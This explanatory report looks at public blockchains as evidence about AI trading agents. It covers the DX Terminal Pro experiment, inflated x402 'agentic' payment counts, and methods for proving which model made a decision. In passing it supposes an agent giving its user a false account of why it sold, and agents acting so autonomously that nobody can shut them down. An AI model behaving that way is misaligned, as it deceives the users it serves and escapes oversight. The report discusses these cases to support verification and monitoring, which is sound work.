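# Public blockchains as a testbed for autonomous agents handling real money

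## What a blockchain records about an agent

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can read. People send it signed transactions, and a network of computers puts them in order. Altering them afterwards is very hard. Bitcoin introduced the idea in 2008 as a way to pay without a bank. Ethereum, its best-known successor, added programs stored on the ledger, which people have since used to build exchanges and lending markets. Automated traders are common there. Many are bots that follow coded rules. Some are now agents in a stronger sense, meaning software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out without a person approving each one.

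Public blockchains openly record the transactions that bots and agents make with real money. Researchers can use these records to study how autonomous agents behave, but the evidence is limited because much less of an agent's activity reaches the ledger than a newcomer might expect.

### The parts of the system

A wallet, or address, is an account on a blockchain. Whoever holds its secret key controls it, and the ledger shows the address but not the holder. To move money, the holder writes a transaction, which is a short message containing the sender's and recipient's addresses, an amount, a running count of the sender's transactions, some optional data and a limit on fees. The holder then uses the key to sign the message. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key. The protocol doesn't check whether the signer is a person, although Ethereum's documentation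 page *Transactions* describes the ordinary kind of account as "managed by a human". A script or the software around a language model can use the key to produce the same kind of signature as a person, so it is hard to tell them apart.

Validators, the computers that maintain Ethereum, collect transactions into blocks, each building on the last. The sender of each transaction pays a fee for the computation it needs, which is measured in units of gas. In an example from *Transactions*, Bob sends Alice 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency). This plain transfer uses 21,000 units at 200 gwei (billionths of an ETH) each, so the fee is 0.0042 ETH. Bob's balance falls by 1.0042 ETH and Alice's rises by 1 ETH. The network destroys 0.00399 ETH of the fee and the validator keeps the rest, and all of these figures are public.

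A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written when a transaction calls it. A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts with pools of two tokens each. A trader pays one token into a pool and takes out the other at a price the contract computes from the pool's holdings. In the simplest design, the contract keeps the product of the two holdings constant. If a pool has 100 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens, the going rate is 10,000 tokens per ETH, but a buyer who pays in 1 ETH gets only 9,901 because the purchase itself moves the price. Traders call this shortfall slippage.

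A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. A second-layer network, or layer 2, is a cheaper and faster blockchain that runs transactions itself and posts the data to Ethereum for security. Base, launched by the American exchange Coinbase, is one of the largest layer 2 networks.

### One trade, from instruction to settlement

In DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event on Base, 3,505 language-model agents traded ETH that their users had put up. The event shows the whole path of a trade. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the logs it kept.

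A trade began with the user's instructions. Users set five sliders from 1 to 5, for settings such as trading activity and trade size, and could add strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry. The system wrote the settings and strategies to the blockchain, where anyone could read them. Operators don't have to do this, and an owner who types instructions into a chat window or a configuration file leaves no public record of them.

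Every four or five minutes, the software compiled a prompt for each agent from fixed rules, the user's settings and strategies, market data for the 12 tokens on offer, the contents of the user's vault (the smart contract holding that user's money) and a list of the agent's recent actions. The operator logged the finished prompt and linked each model call to a prompt identifier or hash (a short code computed from the text). Outsiders can use a hash to confirm that a prompt disclosed later is the original, but they cannot recover the text from it.

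The model, Qwen3-235B, had to answer with exactly one action (buy, sell or observe) and a line or two of reasoning. That answer went into the logs too. "Observe" means leaving the portfolio alone. The 7.5 million calls led to roughly 300,000 actions on the chain, or about one for every 25 calls. The other calls, including every sensible decision to stay out of the market, do not appear on the ledger.

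Ordinary code then checked the model's answer. It rejected malformed output and any trade that named an unlisted token, exceeded the balance or the permitted size, or risked too much slippage. These rejections were not recorded on the chain, so an outside observer can't tell an agent whose software blocked a hundred absurd orders from one that never proposed any.

A trade that passed went out as a signed transaction. The operator's software could swap tokens in the vault but could not withdraw money or change the user's settings. The signature shows that the swap was signed with an authorised key, but not that Qwen chose it.

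After a transaction is signed, it waits in a mempool until it is added to a block, and neither Ethereum nor Base records this wait on its blockchain. Ethereum's mempool is normally public, so other traders can profit by placing their own orders around the ones they see there, which is one form of maximal extractable value (MEV). *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, therefore advises designers to treat public mempools as hostile. According to Base's *Block Building*, its nodes do not share pending transactions with one another but forward them to the sequencer, which orders Base's transactions. However, the company through which a user submits a transaction sees it first, and some such companies sell that view to traders.

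Finally, the sequencer puts the transaction in a block and the exchange's contract runs. After a purchase, the vault has less ETH and more of the token it bought. At this point everything is public, including the transaction's place in the block and the 2.3% in fees paid on each swap.

| Item | Status in DX Terminal Pro | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders and written strategies | Public, on-chain | Other operators can keep these private |
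| Compiled prompt | Private log, with an identifier or hash | A hash can confirm a text but not reveal it |
| Model's answer and stated reasoning | Private log | The stated reasoning may not be the real cause |
| Decision to observe | Private log | Looks like inactivity from outside |
| Rejected trade | Private log | Looks like inactivity from outside |
| Signature | Public, on-chain | Identifies a key, not a person or model |
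| Time in the mempool | Not on the chain | Some intermediaries see it as it happens |
| Place in block, fees, new balances | Public, on-chain | Covers this address only |
| What the user wanted but did not write down | Never recorded | |
| What would have happened without the trade | Never recorded | Researchers have to estimate it |

### What "immutable" means in practice

Alqithami writes that blockchain transactions cannot be undone. This is a sound warning to people who build agents, but it needs some qualification as a description of the record.

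A new block is provisional. Edgington, who coordinates work on making Ethereum settle faster, informally explains finality as the property that "what goes onchain stays onchain". Ethereum finalises a block through two rounds of voting, each lasting 32 slots of 12 seconds, so finality takes at least 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. The average is 960 seconds because a typical transaction lands partway through a round. In normal conditions the latest 63 to 95 blocks are not yet final, and the network can still reorganise them, which means replacing them with a rival version. Short accidental reorganisations happen when a block arrives late, and the displaced transactions usually get into another block soon afterwards. Attackers who reversed a final block by finalising a conflicting history would forfeit at least a third of all the ETH that validators have pledged, or almost 13 million ETH.

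Base's *Transaction Finality* gives three waiting times: about 200 milliseconds until a transaction is in a block, two minutes until its data are on Ethereum, and 20 minutes until the Ethereum block is final. Optimism, the project whose software Base builds on, labels a block "safe" once its data are on Ethereum, because the order of its transactions no longer depends on the sequencer. Base reports that less than 0.00000002% of its transactions have ever been through a reorganisation. Reorganisations hardly matter to a researcher who looks at trades months later, but they matter more to an agent that acts within seconds on a balance that could still change.

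Failed transactions also stay on the record. When a contract call runs out of gas, the network reverses its effects and keeps the fee. An evaluator can count these failures, but not the ones that an operator's checks catch before the transaction is sent.

The bigger qualification on Base is that it has a single sequencer, which Coinbase can replace without anyone else's consent, according to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, a profile by a group that monitors layer-2 networks. If the sequencer ignores a user's transaction, the user can force it in through Ethereum, but this can take 12 hours. In June 2026 an invalid block stopped the chain for about two hours, as The Defiant's *Base Resumes Block Production After Roughly Two-Hour Mainnet Halt* reported, and The Block's *Base suffers second mainnet stall in two days* (2026) described a shorter stoppage the next day. DX Terminal Pro called its model 12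 to 15 times an hour. At that rate, an agent would have made more than 20 calls during the longer halt without being able to trade, and an evaluator who didn't notice the missing blocks would think it had decided to wait.

People with enough authority can also move money without the owner's key. In April 2026 the Security Council of Arbitrum, another layer-2 network, froze 30,766 ETH linked to the KelpDAO theft, worth about $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council upgraded a contract so that it could impersonate a sender, made a transfer in the name of the attacker's address, and then restored the original contract. The ledger kept all its earlier entries, but it now includes a transfer that the wallet's holder never signed, so a transaction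 does not always prove that the sender's key was used.

Flow, a separate blockchain, came closer to erasing part of its transaction history. After a theft of about $3.9 million in December 2025, the network proposed returning to a point before the attack but dropped the plan when developers and others objected, according to *Flow Reverses Rollback Plan After Developer Backlash Over $3.9M Exploit Response*. Flow instead restricted addresses linked to the attacker and destroyed counterfeit tokens, according to its *Dec 27 Technical Post Mortem*.

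Storage is also a problem, because Base posts its data to Ethereum mostly as blobs, a cheap temporary form. Ethereum's nodes normally delete the raw data after about 18 days and keep only a fingerprint. Anyone who later wants the full history of Base needs a node or an archive that kept it. Even so, the entry for a trade that settled on Ethereum or Base months ago is very unlikely to be false, and the serious gaps are in what was never recorded on the chain.

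### What an evaluation needs

To evaluate an agent, a researcher needs to know what the agent is, what task it had, what the outcome was, and what to compare that outcome with. A blockchain records the outcome in unusual detail but identifies the agent only by an address. The task is unknown unless the operator published it, so a wallet that sold at a loss may have made a mistake or followed an instruction to sell at any price. Many other wallets are available for comparison, but their owners had different goals, invested different amounts, and started at different times.

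Researchers accept these difficulties because the usual tests have problems too. A static test uses a fixed set of questions with known answers. Once it is public, the answers can end up in the next model's training text, and that model may then score well by recall. A backtest, which replays old prices, has the same weakness if the model's training text covers that period. Live trading avoids this problem because future prices cannot be in the training text.

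Backtests also leave out the effect of the agent's own trades. Barton and colleagues cite a long literature on how fragile backtests are, and argue that a model can look good in replay and still fail once it faces fees, delays and other agents reacting to the same signal. In a live market, some of those agents try to exploit it. The agent also can't undo its losses. At 2.3% a swap, buying a token and immediately selling it back costs about 4.5% of the money even if the price doesn't change, and an agent that repeats the mistake has less to trade with each time. Alqithami contrasts this with an ordinary web service, such as a weather feed, where a bad request does little harm and a program can try again.

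Live markets are realistic, but nobody can run the same market twice. Two models can answer identical questions in a static test, whereas two agents trading live, even side by side, affect each other's prices.

### Reliability, deception and harm

"Testing agents on-chain" can mean measuring reliability, deception or economic harm. Reliability is whether an agent consistently does what its user asked within the limits set, so measuring it requires the user's instructions as well as the trades. Deception is when an agent's statements lead someone to believe something that its own information contradicts. A token transfer alone contains no statement, so a researcher also needs the agent's messages and evidence of what information it had. Economic harm is the loss an agent causes to its user or others, and measuring it requires estimating how they would have fared otherwise.

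A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the rest. A bot that buys just ahead of other people's orders and sells to them at a worse price may work flawlessly and lie to nobody, but it harms them with every trade. An agent that gives its user a false account of why it sold may still earn a profit. An agent can also follow its instructions exactly and lose all of its user's money on a token that collapses.

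"Real stakes" describes the setting in which an agent trades, where someone pays the fees, the other traders have money of their own, and a mistake can cost a user money. Users put more than 5,000 ETH into DX Terminal Pro, knowing that the event was experimental and that they could lose money. The model, Qwen3-235B, had nothing to lose, because a key gives software control of a wallet but any loss falls on the person whose money is in it. The model reads the balance as text in a prompt, and that text could be identical in paper trading, which is simulated trading at live prices. There is therefore no reason to assume that the model took more care because the money was real. If a model does behave differently with real funds, the difference has to come from what it reads, such as prices that respond to its own trades or a hint in the prompt that this is not a simulation.

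## How many on-chain payments come from AI agents

In October 2026, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted about 138 million payments on Base through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests with stablecoins. Coinbase built x402 with AI agents in mind, and the press took the count as a measure of agents' purchases. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) described developers giving bots an allowance to spend on data and computing power. In *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, Ishtiaque (2026) also attributed the growth in payments to AI agents.

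Most of those payments probably did not come from agents. The best census found that most x402 payments moved money within groups of connected wallets. One attempt to estimate the agents' share of the rest put it between 0.6% and 7.5% by value, but the tests it used had flaws. If the payments had come from agents, researchers could have used public data alone to study how agents handle money on a huge scale.

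### One payment, step by step

Suppose a program needs a weather forecast from a server that charges a tenth of a cent. The program sends an ordinary web request, and the server replies with the price, an address to pay, and status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone unused in the web's rules for years. The program signs an authorisation to move that amount of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, from its wallet to the seller's, and repeats the request with the signature attached. A third party called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the gas fee. The server then sends the forecast.

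The blockchain records only the transfer. On Base, the USDC contract logs the transfer and an event called AuthorizationUsed, which shows that the payer signed a permission and someone else submitted it. Neither entry shows whether the payment used x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats any count based on this event as an upper bound, since other services use the same kind of authorisation. The overestimate can be very large. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers every payment of this type on five chains in August 2026, and 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC from one blockchain to another.

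Even a genuine x402 payment doesn't have to come from an AI. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that anyone can write a script that follows the same steps. A script on a timer sends the same request, signs with the same kind of key and leaves the same two log entries as a language model buying a forecast. The difference is in what happened before the request, which the chain doesn't record.

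Some data providers label x402 payments "agentic" whether or not an agent made them. Dune's *agentic payments* dataset has a row for every x402 settlement. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reported an earlier Chainalysis count of 100 million as "agentic transactions". Both counts select payments by protocol, and the word "agentic" comes from how the protocol's designers hoped people would use it.

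### Who paid whom

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough census, covering 280 days on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. It deserves more weight than the companies' figures because it sets out its rules in full and tests how far the results depend on them.

A USDC transfer was counted as an x402 payment if it produced the AuthorizationUsed event and came through one of 30 known facilitators, which used 129 addresses in total. These two conditions together give 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. The event alone matches $772 million of transfers. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that ever relayed such a payment gives $42.3 billion, because many of those addresses also do unrelated business.

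Other totals differ because analysts count different payments. Hodge counts 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million, but across three chains and since May 2025. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* gives 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million after adjustments. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by late June, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted another 11.6 million on Base in the 30 days to early August. Together these would have taken the total well past Chainalysis's 138 million by the end of September, so Chainalysis must have used a narrower rule than Ling and colleagues.

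The address that submits an x402 transaction belongs to the facilitator, so counting senders would find only 129 facilitator addresses. Ling and colleagues therefore took the signer of each authorisation as the payer and checked that the same address had supplied the money. They found 491,587 payers and 116,781 recipients.

One operator can own thousands of those addresses. The researchers were looking for something close to wash trading, in which one party takes both sides of a trade to make a market look busy. The usual signs are regular timing, identical amounts and wallets funded from the same source. These signs don't work well here because honest agents also run around the clock, a seller that charges a tenth of a cent per request receives many identical payments, and a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account.

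The study relied mainly on whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own circle. The researchers built a graph of addresses connected by x402 payments, the deposits that funded the paying wallets, and recipients' onward transfers. For each busy recipient, or hub, they looked up who had funded the wallets that paid it. If those wallets shared a funder that dealt with almost nobody else, the funder, the wallets and the hub became one cluster. Sharing an exchange or bridge as a funder did not count as a link, because those fund wallets all over the chain. The researchers also treated a batch of addresses as linked if they had the same improbable ending.

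In this scheme, a payment is "fictitious" if the payer and recipient are the same address, or if it belongs to a cluster from which no money ever left. It is "internal" if both addresses are in one cluster from which some money left. All other payments are "unattributed", which means only that the recipient was outside any cluster the researchers had linked to the payer.

| Type of payment | Number | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
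|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | about 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | about 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

The percentages people are most likely to quote, 21.20% and 63.78%, are shares of the number of payments. The order reverses by dollar value, and fictitious payments make up more than half of the total.

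Three wallets made almost all the self-payments, about 27 million in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. These payments make up a fifth of the census. A researcher who treated each payment in the census as one decision by one agent would mostly be studying those three wallets and a few similar operators.

The largest internal cluster belongs to a service called lnpay. A funder put in 10,000 USDC and gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's hub, and 98.34% of the $415,765 that arrived there went back to the funder. This cost the operator $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. These payments would not have been counted as fictitious if even one cent had left the cluster, so 21.20% is a cautious figure.

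"Internal" is a weaker classification. Ling and colleagues do not claim that a single party controls each cluster, and they say some clusters may be the bookkeeping of a wallet company with real customers. They later describe these payments as operators paying among their own addresses, which goes further than the evidence. They also calculated that if the addresses in every cluster based only on shared funding were actually independent, fictitious and internal payments together would still make up 72.38% of payments by count, down from 84.98%.

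### Why anyone would pay themselves

Facilitators pay the gas, so an extra payment costs the payer almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583. Public rankings sort x402 services by number of transactions, and some token promoters cite payment volume, which creates a plausible motive to inflate the count. Ling and colleagues make no claim about what any particular operator intended.

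The change in the count over time fits this explanation better than it fits a growing number of agents. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By January 2026, 14,581 wallets were making an average of 832 each. The longest fall in the count began on 1 January, when Coinbase's facilitator, which had handled 64% of the payments, started to charge a fee. Several fleets of wallets also shut down that month, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

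Chainalysis's evidence of maturing demand looks weaker in this light. Grigera Naón reports that the median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when about 90% of active wallets got another deposit within 30 days. The repeat deposits may mean, as she infers, that developers were funding continuing work, but an operator who fills a wallet, has it pay a hub at once and then refills it would produce the same figures. In one cluster that Ling and colleagues traced, the hub got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

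Self-payment also distorts smaller datasets. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 432,913 payments worth $130,171 through one x402 contract on Base up to September 2026. Most of that money moved on a single day, in transfers that returned it to its source.

### How much was independent

Ling and colleagues could give only a range for payments between independent parties, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The low and high figures come from quite different evidence.

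The upper figure includes every payment that isn't provably fictitious, which comes to $7.4 million of internal payments and $12.8 million of unattributed ones. Internal payments are included because a wallet company's customers might really have been buying something, with the company recording each sale as a transfer within its own cluster. On-chain data can't rule this out because it doesn't show whether a server delivered anything.

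The lower figure counts only the unattributed payments that reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base led to just 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10. Other unattributed money went to unidentified addresses, which could belong to private services or be ordinary wallets. This uncertainty is why the range is so wide, and better clustering alone would not close it.

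Even $187,861 is not quite a guaranteed minimum, because a seller in the catalogue might have paid itself from wallets that the researchers failed to connect to it. The researchers also trained three statistical models on 438 wallets labelled by human annotators. By majority vote, the models marked 87.82% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. That result deserves little weight because the annotators judged wallets by their behaviour, and honest agents and fake customers can behave alike.

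None of these figures is an estimate of spending by AI. The independent total includes payments from a person's script that buys data from an unrelated seller, and it may leave out payments from a real agent that uses a wallet company's internal system. The timing of payments hints that people were involved. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's activity rose and fell over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for wallets paying advertised services, 0.12 for those in internal clusters and 0.08 for those making fictitious payments. So the wallets most likely to belong to real customers were active on something like a human schedule. Their owners might have been giving tasks to agents or running ordinary software.

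### Trying to separate agents from scripts

Hodge then estimated how much x402 spending comes from agents, which is a harder problem. TRM Labs sells blockchain analysis and the published description of the method is brief, so the estimate is best treated as rough.

Hodge started with the $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon and removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million, or 49% of the value. Ling and colleagues' upper limit is similar, at 46% of the value in their data, but the two results don't confirm each other because the analyses cover different chains and periods and exclude payments for different reasons. Hodge's ten-buyer minimum also excludes honest sellers with nine customers and could let through a fleet of 300 connected wallets.

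He then applied a permissive test to what remained. A payer passed if a facilitator had submitted its payments and they varied in amount and averaged less than a dollar. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million. Under the strict test, the pattern also had to last for months, and the payer had to either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payers that passed this test accounted for 0.6% of the $25.62 million, or about $154,000.

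The price condition is meant to separate agents, which explore different services, from scripts, which keep buying the same thing, but varied prices are poor evidence of an agent. Bitquery, another company that sells blockchain data, found a wallet that made 13.2 million payments on Base over 52 days, roughly three a second, at 183,820 different prices. All the payments went to one address, which sent only six transactions of its own, so the wallet was not exploring different services. Hodge's screens would presumably have removed it as a bulk flow from one payer, so it probably did not distort his result.

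Prices can vary because of how the seller charges. A service that bills by document length will charge even a simple script different amounts for different documents. Conversely, an agent that uses one data source at a fixed price would fail the test every time, as Hodge acknowledges. Bitquery found 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent cycling among a few hundred wallets on Polygon. Under the price condition, these would count as scripted payments. That may well be right, but the fixed price alone does not prove it.

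The real share could fall outside the range of 0.6% to 7.5%. It could be higher because the permissive total leaves out agents with a single fixed-price supplier. The strict test would also count a script as an agent if it bought from two sellers for several months at varying prices, so the real share could be below 0.6%.

Bitquery's own labels are no better. Bitquery writes that a ledger does not record whether an AI is behind a wallet, but it labels payments of about a cent or less "agents" on the grounds that people move dollars. People can also make requests that cost a cent or less, so the size of a payment does not show whether an AI sent it.

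### Registered agents

Researchers could instead start from wallets that their owners say belong to agents. ERC-8004 (also written EIP-8004) is a standard for listing agents on a blockchain. Each entry gives an agent an identity number and can describe its services and name its wallet. Users can also leave feedback on the agent. In August 2026, Jin and colleagues at Zhejiang University collected totals of 386,665 identities on 26 networks and 527,270 feedback records.

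Most of the registry's identities are on one network, and most of its feedback is on another. BNB Smart Chain had 61.61% of the identities but 2.22% of the feedback, or about one record for every 20 identities. Base had 10.50% of the identities and 79.46% of the feedback, or about ten records per identity. Four other networks had 2,328 identities in total and no feedback. A feedback record shows that somebody wrote an entry about an agent, so it doesn't directly measure the agent's work either.

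Jin and colleagues looked for activity among identities that offered a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. Only 20,922 identities, or 5.4%, did so. The researchers drew separate samples from Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain, the three networks with the most of these identities. The 746 sampled identities led to 605 different wallets, so the number of identities overstates the number of separate accounts.

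Of those wallets, 445 (73.55%) sent at least one successful transaction between January and the start of August. The share was 91% on BNB Smart Chain but only 40% on Celo, which has the most MCP services. Weighting the three networks by their number of services lowers the overall share to roughly 63%. The share would probably be lower still for the whole registry, because most owners had not made the effort to offer an MCP service.

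One transaction in seven months is also a low threshold for counting a wallet as active. If an entry did not name a separate wallet for the agent, the researchers used the owner's address. An owner who registered during those months could have counted as active because of the registration transaction alone, and any later activity might be the owner's personal trading. The 445 wallets sent 87,359 transactions. Of these, 15% were trades on decentralised exchanges, and the researchers could not classify 52%.

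A count of registered agents therefore includes entries with no working agent behind them and misses agents whose owners never registered them. Hodge says most agents on x402 are unregistered. Registration also adds little to the strict test in his analysis, because nobody checks the owners' claims.

Counts of x402 buyers and sellers can make the market look more active than it is. Jin and colleagues found 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers on Base in 30 days and described a broad population of sellers. In an overlapping period, Bitquery found that 98% of the sellers active in July took fewer than ten payments that month, and under 5% of those small sellers took any payment in August. The constantly active Base wallet that Bitquery identified also began paying in mid-July. If it paid at a steady rate and used facilitators on Jin and colleagues' list, it would account for about two-fifths of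 the 11.6 million payments they counted.

### What a mixed sample does to an evaluation

Researchers who pick agents from the ledger do not know what share of the payments in their sample actually came from agents. Suppose that agents make an error in 10% of their payments and scripts in 1%. The overall error rate would be 1.7% if agents made 7.5% of the payments in the sample, and 1.1% if they made 0.6%. Treating the overall rate as the agents' error rate would understate the true rate about sixfold in the first case and ninefold in the second. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

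Filtering wallets by behaviour also biases any study of that behaviour. A researcher who keeps only wallets with varied payments cannot conclude that agents tend to vary their payments, because the filter removed the ones that don't. The same applies to selecting wallets that trade all night or stay active for months. To learn how agents behave, a researcher has to identify them by something other than the behaviour under study.

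Identifying payments from AI agents usually means starting with an operator. The company behind DX Terminal Pro, for example, knew which wallets belonged to language-model agents because it ran the agents. Outsiders have to trust an operator's logs on this unless it can supply cryptographic evidence of which model ran. Once somebody has identified the wallets, anyone can check the ledger to see what they spent and when, including payments the operator would rather leave out.

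## Ways to prove that a model made the decision

Suppose an operator claims that Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, decided to spend 10 ETH on a token. The ledger records the purchase but not how the decision was made. The operator may have chosen the token without a model, run a cheaper model, or asked Qwen forty times and picked which answer to use.

Four kinds of evidence could help: an entry in an agent registry, a hash published before the trade, a certificate from trusted hardware, and a cryptographic proof that the model produced the answer. Cryptographic proofs improved enough in 2026 to be practical for some large open models. But a proof covers only the step from prompt to answer, so an operator can still cheat before or after that step.

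*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, expresses the property to be proved as Output = Program(Input). Here the program is Qwen with its published weights, the input is the prompt and the output is the order to buy. The equation can hold even if a person wrote the order into the prompt, or if the wallet's owner ignored the output.

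### Registry entries

ERC-8004, the standard for listing agents, has three registries on each blockchain. The Identity Registry lists each agent as a token linked to its owner's description of it. The Reputation Registry holds feedback on agents, and independent checkers can record their assessments of an agent in the Validation Registry.

The owner writes the description, so an entry that names Qwen3-32B shows only that whoever controlled the identity token made that claim. The Validation Registry could supply stronger evidence, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no live deployment of it on the chains it covered. The identity token is also transferable, so a buyer could take over an agent's name and feedback, then run different software under the same name.

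*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for more detailed registry entries that link the operator, the model or software version, the wallet's powers, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Others could then use a dated public statement as evidence against a named operator, which would make lying riskier even though the registry couldn't detect it. The standards are still young. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents had reached final status.

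### Hashes published in advance

An operator can also commit to its records before it trades. It puts the prompt, settings and answer in a file, adds a long random string, computes the file's hash and publishes the hash on the blockchain, ideally in the data field of the trade itself. Without the random string, an outsider who knew the rest of the file could guess a short answer such as "buy", hash the completed file and look for a match. If the operator later discloses the file, a matching hash shows that the file is at least as old as the block and that nobody has edited it since.

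This costs very little, even for a large log. An operator with a million entries can hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one value is left, called a Merkle root. Publishing the root commits the operator to every entry. To prove later that an entry belongs to the log, the operator has to disclose only about 20 other hashes, since 2^20 is just over a million.

But a made-up file also has a valid hash. The operator could have written Qwen's supposed answer by hand, or published hashes of forty different answers and disclosed only one.

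Because Qwen's weights are public, a checker can rerun the model on the disclosed prompt. An honest operator may still fail this test. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that ordinary inference gives slightly different results depending on the software and on how the server groups requests, and that one changed token alters every later one. *TOPLOC* avoids this problem by using a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and the checker needs a copy of the model to verify it. In the published tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

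*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that people can run without having the model. The operator commits to all the intermediate values, then discloses a few of them, and the weights involved, along random paths from the answer back to the prompt. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with the earlier system zkLLM took 388 seconds.

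However, a single check can miss a fraud. If each check had a 5% chance of catching one, 60 independent checks would have about a 95% chance of catching an operator who cheated every time. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring an agent that trades all day than to settling a dispute over one purchase.

### Hardware that holds the key

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The operator publishes the program's source code and loads the program. The hardware then signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the loaded code. A verifier compares that identifier with a hash of the published version.

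The program can also create a wallet key inside the TEE and have the certificate cover the wallet's address. If the key never leaves the TEE, every transaction signed with it came from the attested code. In the example, the signature on the 10 ETH purchase would then be evidence about the decision, unlike an ordinary signature. The key has to be created inside the TEE because an operator who made it elsewhere and copied it in could keep a copy and still trade by hand.

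Allen and colleagues report that the protection adds under 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia's hardware, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

In exchange, the checker has to trust the manufacturer, which could issue valid certificates for a fake machine, and anyone with physical access to the server. Today's server chips defend against malicious software, but their designers gave up some resistance to physical attack to protect large amounts of memory at low cost. An operator who owns the server can therefore tamper with the machine that produces evidence for their own claim, so evidence from a server in someone else's data centre is stronger.

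The attested code can itself have faults. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes attacks on two providers of TEE-protected inference. One provider's server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked as intended, but attackers exploited a flaw in the software inside it. Outside reviewers had noticed an exposed control in that software months earlier but missed the faults that made it dangerous.

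Many agents send their prompts to a closed model on another company's servers. A TEE on the operator's side then covers only the program that sends the prompt and signs the trade. Allen and colleagues describe oracles, systems that can certify that data came from a particular website. An operator could use one to show that a reply came from the model company's server, but anyone checking would still have to trust the company about which model had answered.

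### Wallets and autonomy

Keeping the key out of the operator's reach proves who can carry out a trade, but not who or what chose it. A ten-line script that buys ETH every Monday is plain automation when it runs on a laptop, because its author made the decision in advance and can stop it at any time. If the same script runs in a TEE that holds the only key, nobody can override its trades, but it is no more intelligent. DX Terminal Pro had roughly the opposite arrangement, in which a language model chose the trades but ordinary code could block any of them.

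Autonomy in choosing is separate from autonomy in acting, and having a wallet is not evidence of either. Xia and colleagues put agents on a single scale (assistive, semi-automatic and automatic), which hides the difference. Researchers studying a model's decisions need evidence of autonomy in choosing. Autonomy in acting is not clearly desirable, since it could produce agents that nobody can shut down.

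### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof needs no trusted chip. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After running the model, the operator computes a proof that those weights produce the answer from the prompt, and a checker can verify the proof without the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about the weights beyond that fact.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and checking a product can take less computation than calculating it. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list of n numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for calculating the product the usual way. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Solberg's system,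 Sable, uses a more elaborate method called sumcheck and links the checks from the answer back through every layer to the prompt.

In arithmetic modulo a prime, numbers larger than the prime wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a cheater could change the computation and still satisfy the equations. Solberg therefore limits the size of every quantity. For example, a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers is at most 2^29, which is below Sable's prime of about 2^31.

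These equations also work only with whole numbers, so the operator has to run an integer version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer and ordinary versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. An operator therefore can't normally use Sable to prove a decision that the ordinary version has already made. The loss of ability was small, at least for two Qwen3 models, whose integer versions scored within two points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

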